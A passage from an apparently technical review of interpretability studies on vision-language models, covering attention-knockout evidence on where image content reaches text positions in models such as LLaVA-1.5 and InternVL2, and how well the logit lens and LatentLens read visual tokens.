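Each $E$ measures how much the five most probable words change when the experimenters block one kind of link. $D_l$ fell to −0.5 in shallow layers, where blocking the flow to the question changed the predictions more, and approached 1.2 in deeper ones, where blocking the flow among visual tokens changed them more. But according to the paper's supplement, blocking the flow among visual tokens in deep layers barely changes the predictions, and the ratio is large there because the other effect is even smaller.

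Their pruning method, HiMAP, applies the hypothesis. After layer 2, it discards the half of the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the question. After layer 8, it discards three quarters of the rest, ranking them by attention among visual tokens. With only 72 of the 576 tokens left, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 68.3 on ScienceQA and 77.2 on A-OKVQA, compared with 67.9 and 76.6 without pruning.

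The choice of ranking matters at layer 2, where ranking by attention among visual tokens lowered the scores to 62.4 and 71.7. It matters much less at layer 8, where ranking by attention from the question a second time gave 67.1 and 76.2. That difference of about one point favours the hypothesis, but it concerns which tokens can be dropped rather than where their content goes.

Pruning hurts captioning more. With the same settings, the score on Flickr30k, a captioning benchmark, fell from 50.9 to 47.2, but recovered to 51.3 when the second pruning step came at layer 15 instead of layer 8. Captioning evidently still requires many of the visual tokens between layers 8 and 15, long after the supposed transfer in layers 1–3.

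### The case against transfer in shallow layers

*VisiPruner* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the shallow layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking all attention from text to image in layers 1 and 2 lowered accuracy on GQA from 61.95 to 57.41. The researchers suspected that this loss was a side effect of blocking, because the text positions might need the visual tokens as an attention sink, whatever the tokens contain.

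They tested this with attention merging. Each text position gives the image the same total attention as before, but all of it goes to a single visual token $k$:

$$A'_{ik} = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{I}} A_{iv}, \qquad A'_{ij} = 0 \;\text{ for every other visual token } j$$

The weights on text tokens don't change, and 575 of the 576 visual tokens contribute nothing. Merging in layers 1 and 2 left accuracy at 61.98, the same as for the intact model. Merging in layers 1–7 gave 61.51, compared with 57.18 for ordinary blocking. The choice of token made little difference, as four choices of $k$ in different parts of the image gave scores between 61.55 and 61.98.

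The models seem to need visual tokens as an attention sink only in layer 1. Blocking all visual tokens there lowered the average score across four benchmarks and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 from 72.6 to 65.2. Blocking them in layers 2–7 lowered it only to 72.1, because the system prompt could absorb the attention instead.

From about layer 9, merging no longer helps. In the middle layers, blocking lowered GQA accuracy to 51.73 and merging lowered it to 49.42, so the model is missing content it needs. A small share of the visual tokens supplies most of this content. In layers 9–15, blocking the 10% of visual tokens that receive the most attention lowered accuracy to 54.09, while blocking the 10% that receive the least left it at 61.93.

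According to *VisiPruner*, the shallow text layers identify the type of task in the question. The main evidence comes from applying the unembedding matrix at the last position. When the question asks how many cars are in the picture, "number" is among the top words at layer 10. When it asks about the kind of apple, "typen" (German for "types") appears at layer 7.

These are only a few examples, and many of the other top words are unrelated fragments. Layer 10 also comes after the point where *VisiPruner* starts the middle layers. The evidence that shallow layers transfer little content is much stronger than the evidence for what they do instead.

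### Why the results conflict

| Study | Model | Intervention in shallow layers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Block image to question, nine layers at a time | Answer's probability falls by about 60% |
| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Set attention from question to image to zero, first five layers | Predictions change substantially |
| *VisiPruner* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Block image to text, layers 1–7 | GQA accuracy falls from 61.95 to 57.18 |
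| *VisiPruner* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Merge attention to the image into one token, layers 1–7 | GQA accuracy falls from 61.95 to 61.51 |

Part of the conflict comes from the use of different measures. A 60% fall in probability can leave many answers unchanged, so it may describe damage similar to a five-point loss in accuracy. Model size could also contribute, because the early drop was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, which produced most of the merging results. The tasks also differ, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Yadav and colleagues and *VisiPruner* both used GQA.

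These studies differ most importantly in what replaces the blocked attention. Ordinary blocking hurts performance in all of them, and one visual token is enough to undo most of the harm. This strongly suggests that the early drop isn't mainly due to losing detailed image content.

Not all findings fit the idea that visual tokens act only as a sink. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found most of the early drop when they blocked only the patches outside the relevant objects, even though the object patches remained open and should have served as a sink. In the *VisiPruner* experiments, by contrast, blocking either half of the visual tokens in shallow layers made almost no difference. The wider window in the first study may explain the discrepancy, since nine layers starting from layer 0 extend to the edge of the middle layers.

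Yin and colleagues describe blocking attention by setting the attention weights themselves to zero. If they did this after the softmax, all other weights stayed as they were, and removing a sink whose value vector adds almost nothing would have had almost no effect. Since the predictions changed, the visual tokens must then have added something in those layers.

What they added may have little to do with the particular photograph. *VisiPruner* reports that the value vectors of visual and text tokens differ markedly in layer 1, so the text positions might need some visual vector there, almost regardless of its content. Or a single patch might carry a rough impression of the whole scene, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. Merging would then preserve the general content that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues describe. Merging the attention into a token from a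 different photograph could distinguish these explanations. Accuracy should hold if any visual vector is enough, and fall if the model needs a general impression of the original image.

Merging also doesn't remove the loss entirely. For layers 1–7, *VisiPruner* reports a drop from 1507.6 to 1411.2 on MME's perception tasks and from 58.2 to 56.8 on TextVQA. The table labels these scores as ordinary blocking, but the GQA score listed with them matches the run with merging, so they probably come from that run too. If so, shallow layers transfer a little useful content.

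Most of the transfer that matters to LLaVA-1.5's answers probably happens in the middle layers. Neo and colleagues' blocking experiments also suggest that important transfer happens beyond the shallow layers, and *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that models can do without visual tokens in the first six layers. So the claim that most of the transfer is complete by layer 3 looks doubtful.

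### Descriptions from a much larger model

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied InternVL2-76B, which is about ten times the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked it to describe 80 photographs and blocked different routes from the image to the description. GPT-4 then listed the objects in the descriptions written with and without blocking, and they compared the lists by F1 score, which falls when objects are missing or invented. Because GPT-4 doesn't list objects consistently, a score of about 0.8 means that blocking did no detectable damage.

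In one experiment, the generated words couldn't attend to the visual tokens in any layer, so image content could reach them only through the prompt, "describe the image". The F1 score was still 0.4. For a photograph of a black cat in a bathroom sink, the model mentioned the cat and the sink but no longer mentioned the faucet or the toothpaste. The tokens of this generic prompt had evidently stored a rough description of the photograph.

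Blocking the prompt's tokens from attending to the image instead, while still letting the generated tokens attend to it, reduced the score to zero. The model replied that it had no access to visual content, or kept repeating "I'm sorry". Kaduri and colleagues take this as proof that the prompt's tokens are essential to representing the image. But the model may have refused because those tokens contained no sign of an image, and a refusal wouldn't include the image's details even if the model had access to them. The score of 0.4 is better evidence that the prompt's tokens store visual information.

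The stored description is too coarse for most specific questions. The researchers kept the hidden states from "describe the image" and used them to answer yes-or-no questions from MME. With only the prompt's tokens, average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 73.5% on types of scene but only 46.7% on colours. Adding the 5% of visual tokens that received the most attention raised the average to 81.5%, close to the full model's 84.8%.

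Kaduri and colleagues also blocked attention to the image in every layer except 20–40, about a quarter of the network. The F1 score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81, even when the block applied to all text positions. The shallow layers were therefore unnecessary for transfer, and the larger model apparently doesn't need visual tokens as an attention sink there. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the transfer happened in layers 4–20. That range covers half the network, so transfer was less localized, but it excludes the first three layers, which Yin and colleagues consider decisive.

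Small details seem to come straight from the visual tokens. The researchers took 231 objects that disappeared from the descriptions when generated words couldn't attend to the image. When the intact model wrote the words for these objects, its attention in the middle layers peaked on or right next to the object in almost 73% of cases. On GQA, by contrast, blocking the last position from attending to the image hardly mattered. A question about a dog specifies which content to collect before the answer begins, whereas a request to describe the image leaves this open, so the model may have to look up each object as it mentions it.

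### From one word to whole answers

Probabilities are awkward to compare for long answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes accumulate. If each of 125 tokens becomes 5% less probable, the whole answer becomes 99.84% less probable. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, correct for this by taking the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens:

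$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{p}^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} \times 100\%$$

Here $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are the probabilities of the answer without and with blocking. In the example, $\Delta$ is −5%, whatever the length.

Because the correction takes an average, it can hide a large effect on one crucial word. If blocking makes a single number in a 125-token answer ten times less probable and affects nothing else, $\Delta$ is only about −2%. Saporita and colleagues therefore also examine individual words.

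The experiments covered LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2-11B-Vision, which uses cross-attention layers like Flamingo. They again used nine-layer windows and focused mainly on correct answers. The tasks were TextVQA, image captioning, and ChartQA, in which the models wrote out their reasoning before answering questions about charts.

Most of the transfer from image to text again happened in early to middle layers, but its pattern varied with the model and the task. The route through the question was less exclusive than for one-word answers, because models reading text in an image or writing a caption also relied directly on the visual tokens, even after the prompt had absorbed image content. In the chart questions, the image contributed throughout the written reasoning, while the final answer came mainly from that reasoning. These results agree with what Kaduri and colleagues found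 for descriptions, and suggest that the direct route is negligible in GQA because the task calls for short answers to specific questions.

Articles, pronouns and prepositions hardly depended on the image, which makes sense. Words for spatial, temporal or procedural relations depended on it strongly, including "look" and "final", as in "final answer". But nothing in a chart corresponds to "final", so its probability may have fallen because blocking disrupted the model's computation in general. The same disruption might also affect other words.

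### What knockout can miss

Knockout detects only transfer that the model can't replace, so a flat curve is weak evidence that nothing moves. As with truncation, redundancy can hide an effect. If the question positions can collect the dog's content at either layer 10 or layer 20, blocking just one of those layers may change nothing. Content can also reach the question indirectly. If an experimenter stops the question positions from attending to the dog's patches, patches further down the image can still pick up information about the dog and pass it on.

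Leaving only a few layers open, as Kaduri and colleagues did, has the opposite limitation. It shows which layers can transfer visual information to the text positions when the others can't, but the transfer may be distributed differently across layers in the intact model.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tried window widths from 1 to 15 layers on one type of question. As the windows widened, the probability fell further and the two drops gradually merged into one. The figures of 60% and 21% are specific to nine-layer windows, so a drop centred on layer 10 could come from anywhere between layers 6 and 14.

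No model encountered blocked attention in training, and models can react to it strangely, as the repeated apologies from InternVL2-76B show. Merging is also unfamiliar to the model, though it is reassuring that it does no harm in shallow layers. A gentler test would keep the attention weights and replace the visual tokens' value vectors, a few layers at a time, with those from another photograph. If the question positions then carried content from the wrong photograph into the answer, the experimenter would know in which layers it had entered.

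## The logit lens and what it shows at visual token positions

Attention knockout can show in which layers content leaves the visual tokens, but not what form that content takes. To find out, researchers most often use the logit lens. They take a hidden state from the middle of the network, multiply it by the unembedding matrix as if it came from the last layer, and look at the words with the highest scores. For a visual token on the dog's head, the top word might be "dog", "ear" or a meaningless fragment.

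### Reading a prediction before it is finished

A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 for GPT-2, a text-only language model. In early layers, it tends to give nonsense or a rough guess at the next word, but its scores are often close to GPT-2's final prediction well before the last layer.

This works because each layer adds to a running sum, which the unembedding matrix finally reads. Write $w_v$ for the column of that matrix that belongs to word $v$, and $L$ for the number of layers. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors, the final logit is

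$$w_v \cdot h_n^L = w_v \cdot h_n^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_v \cdot (a_n^l + f_n^l)$$

The score of "dog" is therefore the input's contribution plus one contribution from each layer. In a 32-layer model, the lens at layer 20 gives the same sum without the last 12 terms. If most layers raise the right word's score, the incomplete sum may already favour it.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens can read middle layers. These layers could store "dog" in directions unrelated to the word's column in the unembedding matrix, and a late layer could convert it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for the text models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

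### The calculation with three words

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the vocabulary had three words with the columns dog (1, 0), cat (0.5, 0.5) and the (0, 1). A hidden state of (2, 1) then gives these logits:

$$\text{dog: } 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 = 2, \qquad \text{cat: } 2 \cdot 0.5 + 1 \cdot 0.5 = 1.5, \qquad \text{the: } 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$$

The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the reading is "dog".

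This leaves out a step. LLaVA's language model normalizes the final hidden state before the unembedding matrix reads it. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A faithful lens does the same to the earlier hidden state:

$$p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^l)\right), \qquad \mathrm{Norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}$$

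Here $g$ holds the gains and $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. If both gains are 1, the hidden state (2, 1) becomes about (1.26, 0.63), and the probability of "dog" drops from 0.51 to 0.44. The hidden state (20, 10) points in the same direction and also gives 0.44, but without normalization it would give 0.99. Visual tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens, as Neo and colleagues note, so skipping normalization can make their readings look far more certain than they should.

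The gains can also change the top word. With gains of 0.5 and 2, the normalized state becomes about (0.63, 1.26), and the top word changes to "the".

Papers on visual tokens often leave the normalization step out of their formulas. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) multiplies the hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix, and Veikherman and colleagues write the calculation the same way. The code for either paper may still normalize the hidden state first. Until that is clear, it is risky to compare probabilities from different papers.

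The lens also returns a top word for every hidden state, even one that has nothing to do with words, because the softmax has to spread a total probability of one over the vocabulary.

### Why visual tokens looked like a bad case

In a study of LLaVA-1.5-7B posted in October 2024, Neo and colleagues call it surprising that the logit lens works on visual tokens. Earlier research had found that decoding the connector's output through the vocabulary gives nothing meaningful, and multimodal training computes no loss at visual positions.

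At a text position, the logit lens gives an unfinished version of a prediction that the model will eventually make. This explanation doesn't apply at a visual token position, such as a patch on a dog's head, because the model never applies the unembedding matrix there and so makes no prediction.

One hypothesis about text models is that their feed-forward networks build predictions by promoting concepts that correspond to vocabulary items. Neo and colleagues suggest that this may extend to images. This seems plausible because the language model learned from text before it received any images, and it uses the same weights at every position. If a feed-forward network learned to add the direction of "dog" whenever a text position contained evidence of a dog, it could do the same for a visual token with similar content. The logit lens readings might then be a side effect of training on text that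 LLaVA doesn't need to answer questions about images.

### Finding the object's tokens

Reading "dog" from the dog's patches is informative only if those patches hold the information about the dog. Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens with average ones and found that the object's patches do hold the information about it. They started from 4,318 photographs in COCO, a collection of images with labelled objects. Each photograph had fewer than four labelled objects and a single, small instance of the object being studied.

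They checked whether descriptions still named the object and whether the answer to "Is there a dog in this image?" changed from "yes" to "no". On a separate set of 100 images, they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?", started the answer with "It is a", and compared the next word before and after the replacement.

Random tokens served as one baseline. For a harder one, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each visual token contributes to the answer "yes". These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, as percentages of initially correct answers that became wrong:

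| Replaced tokens | Number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Selected by gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Selected by gradients | 100 | 76.9 | 51.3 | 84.4 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
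| Random | 250 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The paper's caption says that lower percentages mean a greater impact, but its columns give decreases, so higher numbers mean more damage.

Replacing 33 tokens around the object harmed performance more than replacing the 40 tokens with the highest gradient scores, even on the yes-or-no question used to compute those scores. Including the adjacent tokens more than doubled the effect of replacing the object's tokens alone, probably because the vision encoder spreads an object's content slightly beyond its outline.

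These numbers seem to come from a sample much smaller than 4,318. In the first two result columns, every percentage is a multiple of 1/39 for object and gradient-selected tokens, and of 1/41 for random tokens. The LLaVA-1.5 results for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are therefore probably based on about 40 images. If 28 of 39 descriptions lost the object, the true share could plausibly be between 56% and 83%.

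Chance can't explain the difference from random tokens. The lead over gradient-selected tokens, 28 images to 19, is less certain. The evidence for that lead is stronger in a second model, LLaVA-Phi. Replacing the object tokens and those adjacent to them changed 86.5% of its yes-or-no answers, while replacing 40 gradient-selected tokens changed 26.6%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 488 images.

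### A quarter of the patches at the best layer

To test the logit lens, Neo and colleagues used 170 other COCO images with much larger objects, about half the width and a third of the height of the picture. At every layer, they took the top-scoring word at each of the object's visual tokens and counted how often it matched the object's class. The share of matches in each image's best layer averaged 23.7%. At that rate, if an object covered a sixth of the image and so had 96 visual tokens, the top word would match its class at about 23 of them.

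The best layer was 25.7 on average, out of 33 counting the input. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5% across 253 images, with the best layer at 25.1 out of 29. Qwen2-VL also gave some correct readings in the early layers, where LLaVA-1.5 gave none. The researchers suggest that the output of Qwen2-VL's adapter (its counterpart to LLaVA's connector) may match words better from the start, but they didn't test this.

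Choosing the best layer separately for each image makes the share of an object's patches that give the right word look higher than it would at any fixed layer. Suppose that in one image 30% of the patches give the right word at layer 20 and 10% at layer 30, and in another image the percentages are reversed. Averaging the best result for each image gives 30%, but each layer averages only 20% across the two images. The average best layer would be 25, where the share might be even lower.

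In another respect the measure is strict, because only the class name counts. "Ear", "fur" or "puppy" on a dog would count as failures even though each describes the patch well. The figure also doesn't measure how often "dog" appears at lawn patches, which a reader would need to know before treating the readings as a map of where the dog is. This matters in practice because Neo and colleagues propose using the readings for coarse segmentation.

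The peak comes surprisingly late, because by that depth LLaVA-1.5-7B no longer needs the visual tokens for short answers, though it still needs them for captions.

### Parts, textures and stray numbers

Many readings are more specific than an object's class. On a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found "swe" (as in "sweater"), but also "diam" and "cross", which fit the pattern. On the face of a child in a go-kart, they found "look" and "gaz" rather than "face".

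Vocabulary items are often fragments of words, so some readings require guesswork. Neo and colleagues completed "diam" as "diamond", which suits a sweater, but it could also be the start of "diameter". They also selected these examples by hand from a range of middle and deep layers, so the examples show that such readings occur but not how often.

At some visual tokens, the lens showed words in languages other than English, such as the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month" in the tokens of one photograph. This puzzled the researchers because LLaVA's language model descends from Llama, a family of text models. An earlier study had found that the lens tended to show English words in Llama's middle layers even when the input text wasn't in English.

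Some deep layers give less vivid words. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the lens to layers 26–28 and found that many patches gave a comma, "a" or "in". After the removal of a component of the hidden states that the paper attributes to a general bias towards text, the same patches gave "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Krojer and colleagues report a different failure, where the top word is a plausible continuation rather than a description, such as "potato" where their own method gives "couch".

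In the study by Neo and colleagues, the strangest logit lens readings were number words on background patches. In a picture of several apples, these words possibly referred to how many apples there were, which is a property of the whole picture. When the researchers replaced these tokens with average tokens, the model's description didn't change, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on them for the count. The number words also still appeared in the lens at those positions.

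The second result is more informative. The numbers remained after those tokens were replaced, so the connector could not have delivered them in those tokens. The language model must have produced them itself, presumably by gathering content from other patches through attention. Neo and colleagues conclude that the numbers may be artifacts of the language model's processing.

A real count could also arise in this way. The model might count the apples it has processed so far and store the result at whatever positions have room. Comparing photographs of three, five and seven apples would help distinguish a real count from an artifact, which shouldn't vary with the number of apples. Even a correct count could be useless to the model, and the unchanged description suggests that the model didn't need these copies, at least.

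### From the object to the last position

The third experiment by Neo and colleagues used attention knockout to find out whether the model takes object content directly from the visual tokens. They ran it on their 100 open questions, with windows of about ten layers. In some runs they blocked attention from the last position to selected visual tokens. In others they blocked attention from the bottom row of the image to the rest of it, to test an earlier suggestion that the model summarizes the picture in that row. A value of 1.00 means that blocking did no damage:

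| Blocked source | Target | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Last position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | Last position | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | Last position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All visual tokens except the object and adjacent ones | Last position | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
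| Object and adjacent tokens | Bottom row | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All visual tokens except the bottom row | Bottom row | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Blocking the object did the most harm in layers 15–24, so the last position seems to collect some of the object's content directly, and rather late. LLaVA-Phi gave a similar result. The bottom row plays no detectable role in this task.

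With the object and its adjacent tokens blocked in every layer, the model still got two thirds of the answers right. The object's content must therefore also have reached the last position indirectly, for example through the words of the question or the supplied "It is". The direct route probably matters more here than it did on GQA because "What is on the bed?", like a request for a description, doesn't identify the object before the model has to name it.

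Neo and colleagues interpret the 0.88 in the first window as a sign that the model takes in the wider context early. Since blocking layers 5–14 did no harm, the loss must depend on the first four layers. In those layers, *VisiPruner* traced much of the damage from blocking to a missing attention sink rather than missing content. Neo and colleagues left the object's tokens unblocked, which may or may not provide enough of a sink.

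In their abstract, Neo and colleagues combine the two findings and say that the last position extracts object information from the refined, word-like representations. The experiments don't establish that the information comes from the word-like part of a patch's representation, because blocking attention removes everything the patch could pass on, not only that part. Researchers have since tried to test the word-like part alone by editing hidden states they found with the lens.

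### Colours, materials and shapes

Later researchers have mostly used the lens as an established tool. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026), for example, shows the top words on the patches of a bus at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In October 2026, Veikherman and colleagues asked whether the lens can reveal an object's attributes as well as its name. They used LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6,074 photographs with labelled colours, materials and shapes.

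Instead of the top word, they compare ranks. Let $\mathcal{T}^+$ contain the spellings of the right word, such as "yellow" with and without a capital letter, and let $\mathcal{T}^-$ contain those of all the other colours on their list. The score of visual token $i$ at layer $l$ is the share of wrong words that rank below the best-placed spelling of the right one:

$$s_l(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^-|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{T}^-} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{rank}_l(i, u) > \min_{v \in \mathcal{T}^+} \mathrm{rank}_l(i, v)\right]$$

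Suppose that "yellow" ranks only 900th for a patch on a yellow car, but 36 of the 40 entries for other colours rank lower. The score is 36/40, or 0.9, although the top word alone would reveal nothing about colour. The researchers average this score over the object's patches and train a small classifier on the averages from all layers.

For LLaVA-1.6, the classifier reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for colour and material and 0.91 for shape. This area is the probability that a correct attribute scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. A simpler method that uses only the highest probability the right word reaches at any patch and layer scored 0.79 for colour, 0.83 for material and 0.64 for shape. The lens output evidently contains much more information than its top words, though some of the gain may come from keeping the layers separate. Shape was the hardest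 attribute for both models. Veikherman and colleagues suggest that a small patch can show that a table is red or wooden, but not that it is round.

The pattern across depth is less regular than in the earlier study. Evidence generally becomes stronger towards the upper layers, but in Qwen2.5-VL, evidence of material is already strong in the early layers, while evidence of colour and of the object itself rises sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6, object evidence grows more gradually. The pattern also differs between objects. The patches of a plate gave nothing useful until the middle layers, where "plate", "white" and "round" appeared. For a hat and a bowl, the correct noun ranked at the top in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. Visual content therefore tends to become readable in the middle to late layers, but there is no single layer at which this happens.

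### Words on video tokens

*CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) applied the same tools to video. A video model turns each of several frames into visual tokens and places them in the sequence frame by frame. The study used questions about everyday actions, such as which object a person picked up, and kept only cases that the model answered correctly with the original video and incorrectly with the object masked.

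The two measures were how many of the object's tokens had the right word ranked first, and the average probability of the right word. Both stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off. In the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, the rise began around layer 40. Of the later uses of the logit lens, this one repeats the original pattern most clearly. It also fills a gap in the earlier evidence by showing that the rise was much weaker for comparison tokens than for tokens on the object.

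The probabilities need to be interpreted with some caution. The formula again contains no normalization, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the fragments of a word. If a tokenizer splits "microwave" into "mic", "row" and "ave", a visual token that gives "row" a high probability for some other reason counts as evidence of a microwave.

The words that the logit lens decodes at one position can also change from frame to frame. In a video of a person standing up, words related to sitting still appeared after the movement had begun, and words related to standing replaced them only gradually. The researchers take this as a sign that the models describe each frame in turn rather than represent the movement itself.

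In another experiment, they replaced the object's visual tokens with the embedding of its name. Accuracy on open questions had fallen to 17.3% when they used average tokens instead, but rose to 82.9% with the name. They infer that the model's reasoning relies on language-like representations of objects. But the inserted name was often the answer itself. If the question is which object the person took and the input contains the word "towel", the model can copy it. The result shows that a word can replace the visual tokens, but not that the model normally turns those tokens into words.

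Finally, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the layers where words emerge matter for reasoning about time. They amplified attention heads that attend to many frames, a few layers at a time. In layers 20–25 of Qwen2.5-VL, this raised the score on TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding, from 73.6 to 76.0 with 16 frames and from 74.6 to 75.4 with 32. For the video-trained LLaVA-OneVision, the largest gain was 0.8 points, in layers 25–30. The image-trained LLaVA-OneVision did slightly worse with amplification anywhere from layer 15 to layer 30, although they describe the improvements as consistent across models. This model's only gains, of 0.2 points, came from earlier layers, where the lens shows almost nothing.

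## How accurately the logit lens describes a visual token

The logit lens can miss content that a visual token holds, as when it returns "the" for a patch on the dog's head, or name content that the token doesn't hold, as when it returns "dog" for a patch of lawn. If the lens misses content in the shallow layers, the finding that words emerge in the middle to late layers may show where the lens starts to work rather than where the content first appears.

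### How a turning vector can look like new content

Suppose again that hidden states have only two numbers, and that the unembedding matrix has the columns dog (1, 0) and the (0, 1), which are at right angles. A token on the dog's head holds a vector of length 1 that stands for its dog content. The length and the meaning of this vector never change, but each layer turns it a little, from 80 degrees away from the "dog" direction in an early layer to 20 degrees in a late one. At an angle $\theta$, the two scores are

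$$w_{\text{dog}} \cdot h = \cos\theta, \qquad w_{\text{the}} \cdot h = \sin\theta$$

At 80 degrees, "the" scores 0.98 and "dog" scores 0.17, while at 20 degrees "dog" scores 0.94 and "the" scores 0.34. The top word switches at 45 degrees, so a researcher relying on the lens would conclude that the model recognized the dog about halfway through the network. Normalization doesn't change which word ranks first, because with equal gains it multiplies both scores by the same number.

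A probe trained separately at each layer could detect the dog content throughout, even though dog tokens point in different directions in the early and late layers. It would only require that, within each layer, dog tokens point in a different direction from tokens without a dog.

The same geometry can produce the opposite error. If the vector for grass lies 20 degrees from the vector for "dog" at some layer, the lens will label the grass tokens "dog".

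Testing whether real models behave like this requires applying a second method to the same layers. In one case, the lens and linear probes agreed. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) applied both to a model that estimates floodwater depth from photographs. The lens gave incoherent fragments in layers 3–23 and readable words only in layers 28–38, and the probes also detected information about water depth mainly in the last layers. This information therefore seems to have become available late. But the model takes in images through cross-attention, so the result may not carry over to visual tokens in the text sequence.

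### Matching visual tokens to words in sentences

In the broadest comparison for visual tokens, Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens, which they presented at ICML 2026, against the logit lens and the even simpler input-embedding lens. The input-embedding lens finds the vocabulary items whose input embeddings are closest in direction to the hidden state.

Both older methods compare a hidden state from the middle of the network with vectors from its input or output end. LatentLens compares it with the hidden states of words partway through the network. In the invented example, the early-layer hidden state of the word "dog" in a sentence might also lie 80 degrees from the unembedding column for "dog" and match the visual token perfectly, even though the logit lens gives "the" for both.

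The method has three steps:

1. Build an index. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, through the language model as plain text. A typical one is "the door of a pickup truck". They stored the hidden states of the word pieces at eight layers, with at most 20 examples per vocabulary item at each layer, which came to about 2.5 million vectors.
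2. Compare the visual token's hidden state $h$ with every stored vector $r$, including those from other layers, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

3. Return the five closest matches, each with the sentence it came from.

Dividing by the lengths is useful because the vectors of visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times longer than those of text tokens. The sentence containing the matched word can also show what the word means. For one patch on a building, the match was "stories" in "building with many stories", where it means floors. In a sample of 50 good matches, the words before the matched word made the reading more informative in 64% of them and were misleading in 8%.

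Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They trained nine themselves, combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector, so the language models had never adapted to images. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### GPT-5 as the judge

GPT-5 judged whether the words fit each patch, because there were far too many readings for people to rate. It was given the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words that a method had returned. It sorted the fitting words into three kinds. Concrete words name something visible in the box, abstract words describe a related idea, and global words name something elsewhere in the image. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word of any kind fit.

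To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.68:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two published figures imply that $p_e$ is about 0.51, so the judge's agreement with the human raters was roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is respectable, but the judge still differed from the raters in about one case in six. The figures pool all three methods, so the judge's mistakes could still favour one of them.

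| Method | Compares the hidden state with | Tokens judged interpretable, average over 15 models | Range in the nine trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Columns of the unembedding matrix | 24% | Below 25% in shallow layers, 60–80% in deep layers of the OLMo models |
| Input-embedding lens | Input embeddings of the vocabulary | 32% | 34–62% for OLMo, 20–50% for Llama 3, below 20% for Qwen2 |
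| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in sentences | 68% | 60–85% in most layers, about 53% in the last layer of some OLMo models |

The logit lens's average hides a steep rise in the later layers of some models. In the OLMo models it reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of 32, in the same range as LatentLens at that depth. Three of the nine models (Llama 3 with SigLIP or DINOv2, and Qwen2 with SigLIP) had no comparable rise, so a good result on one model is a poor reason to trust the lens on another.

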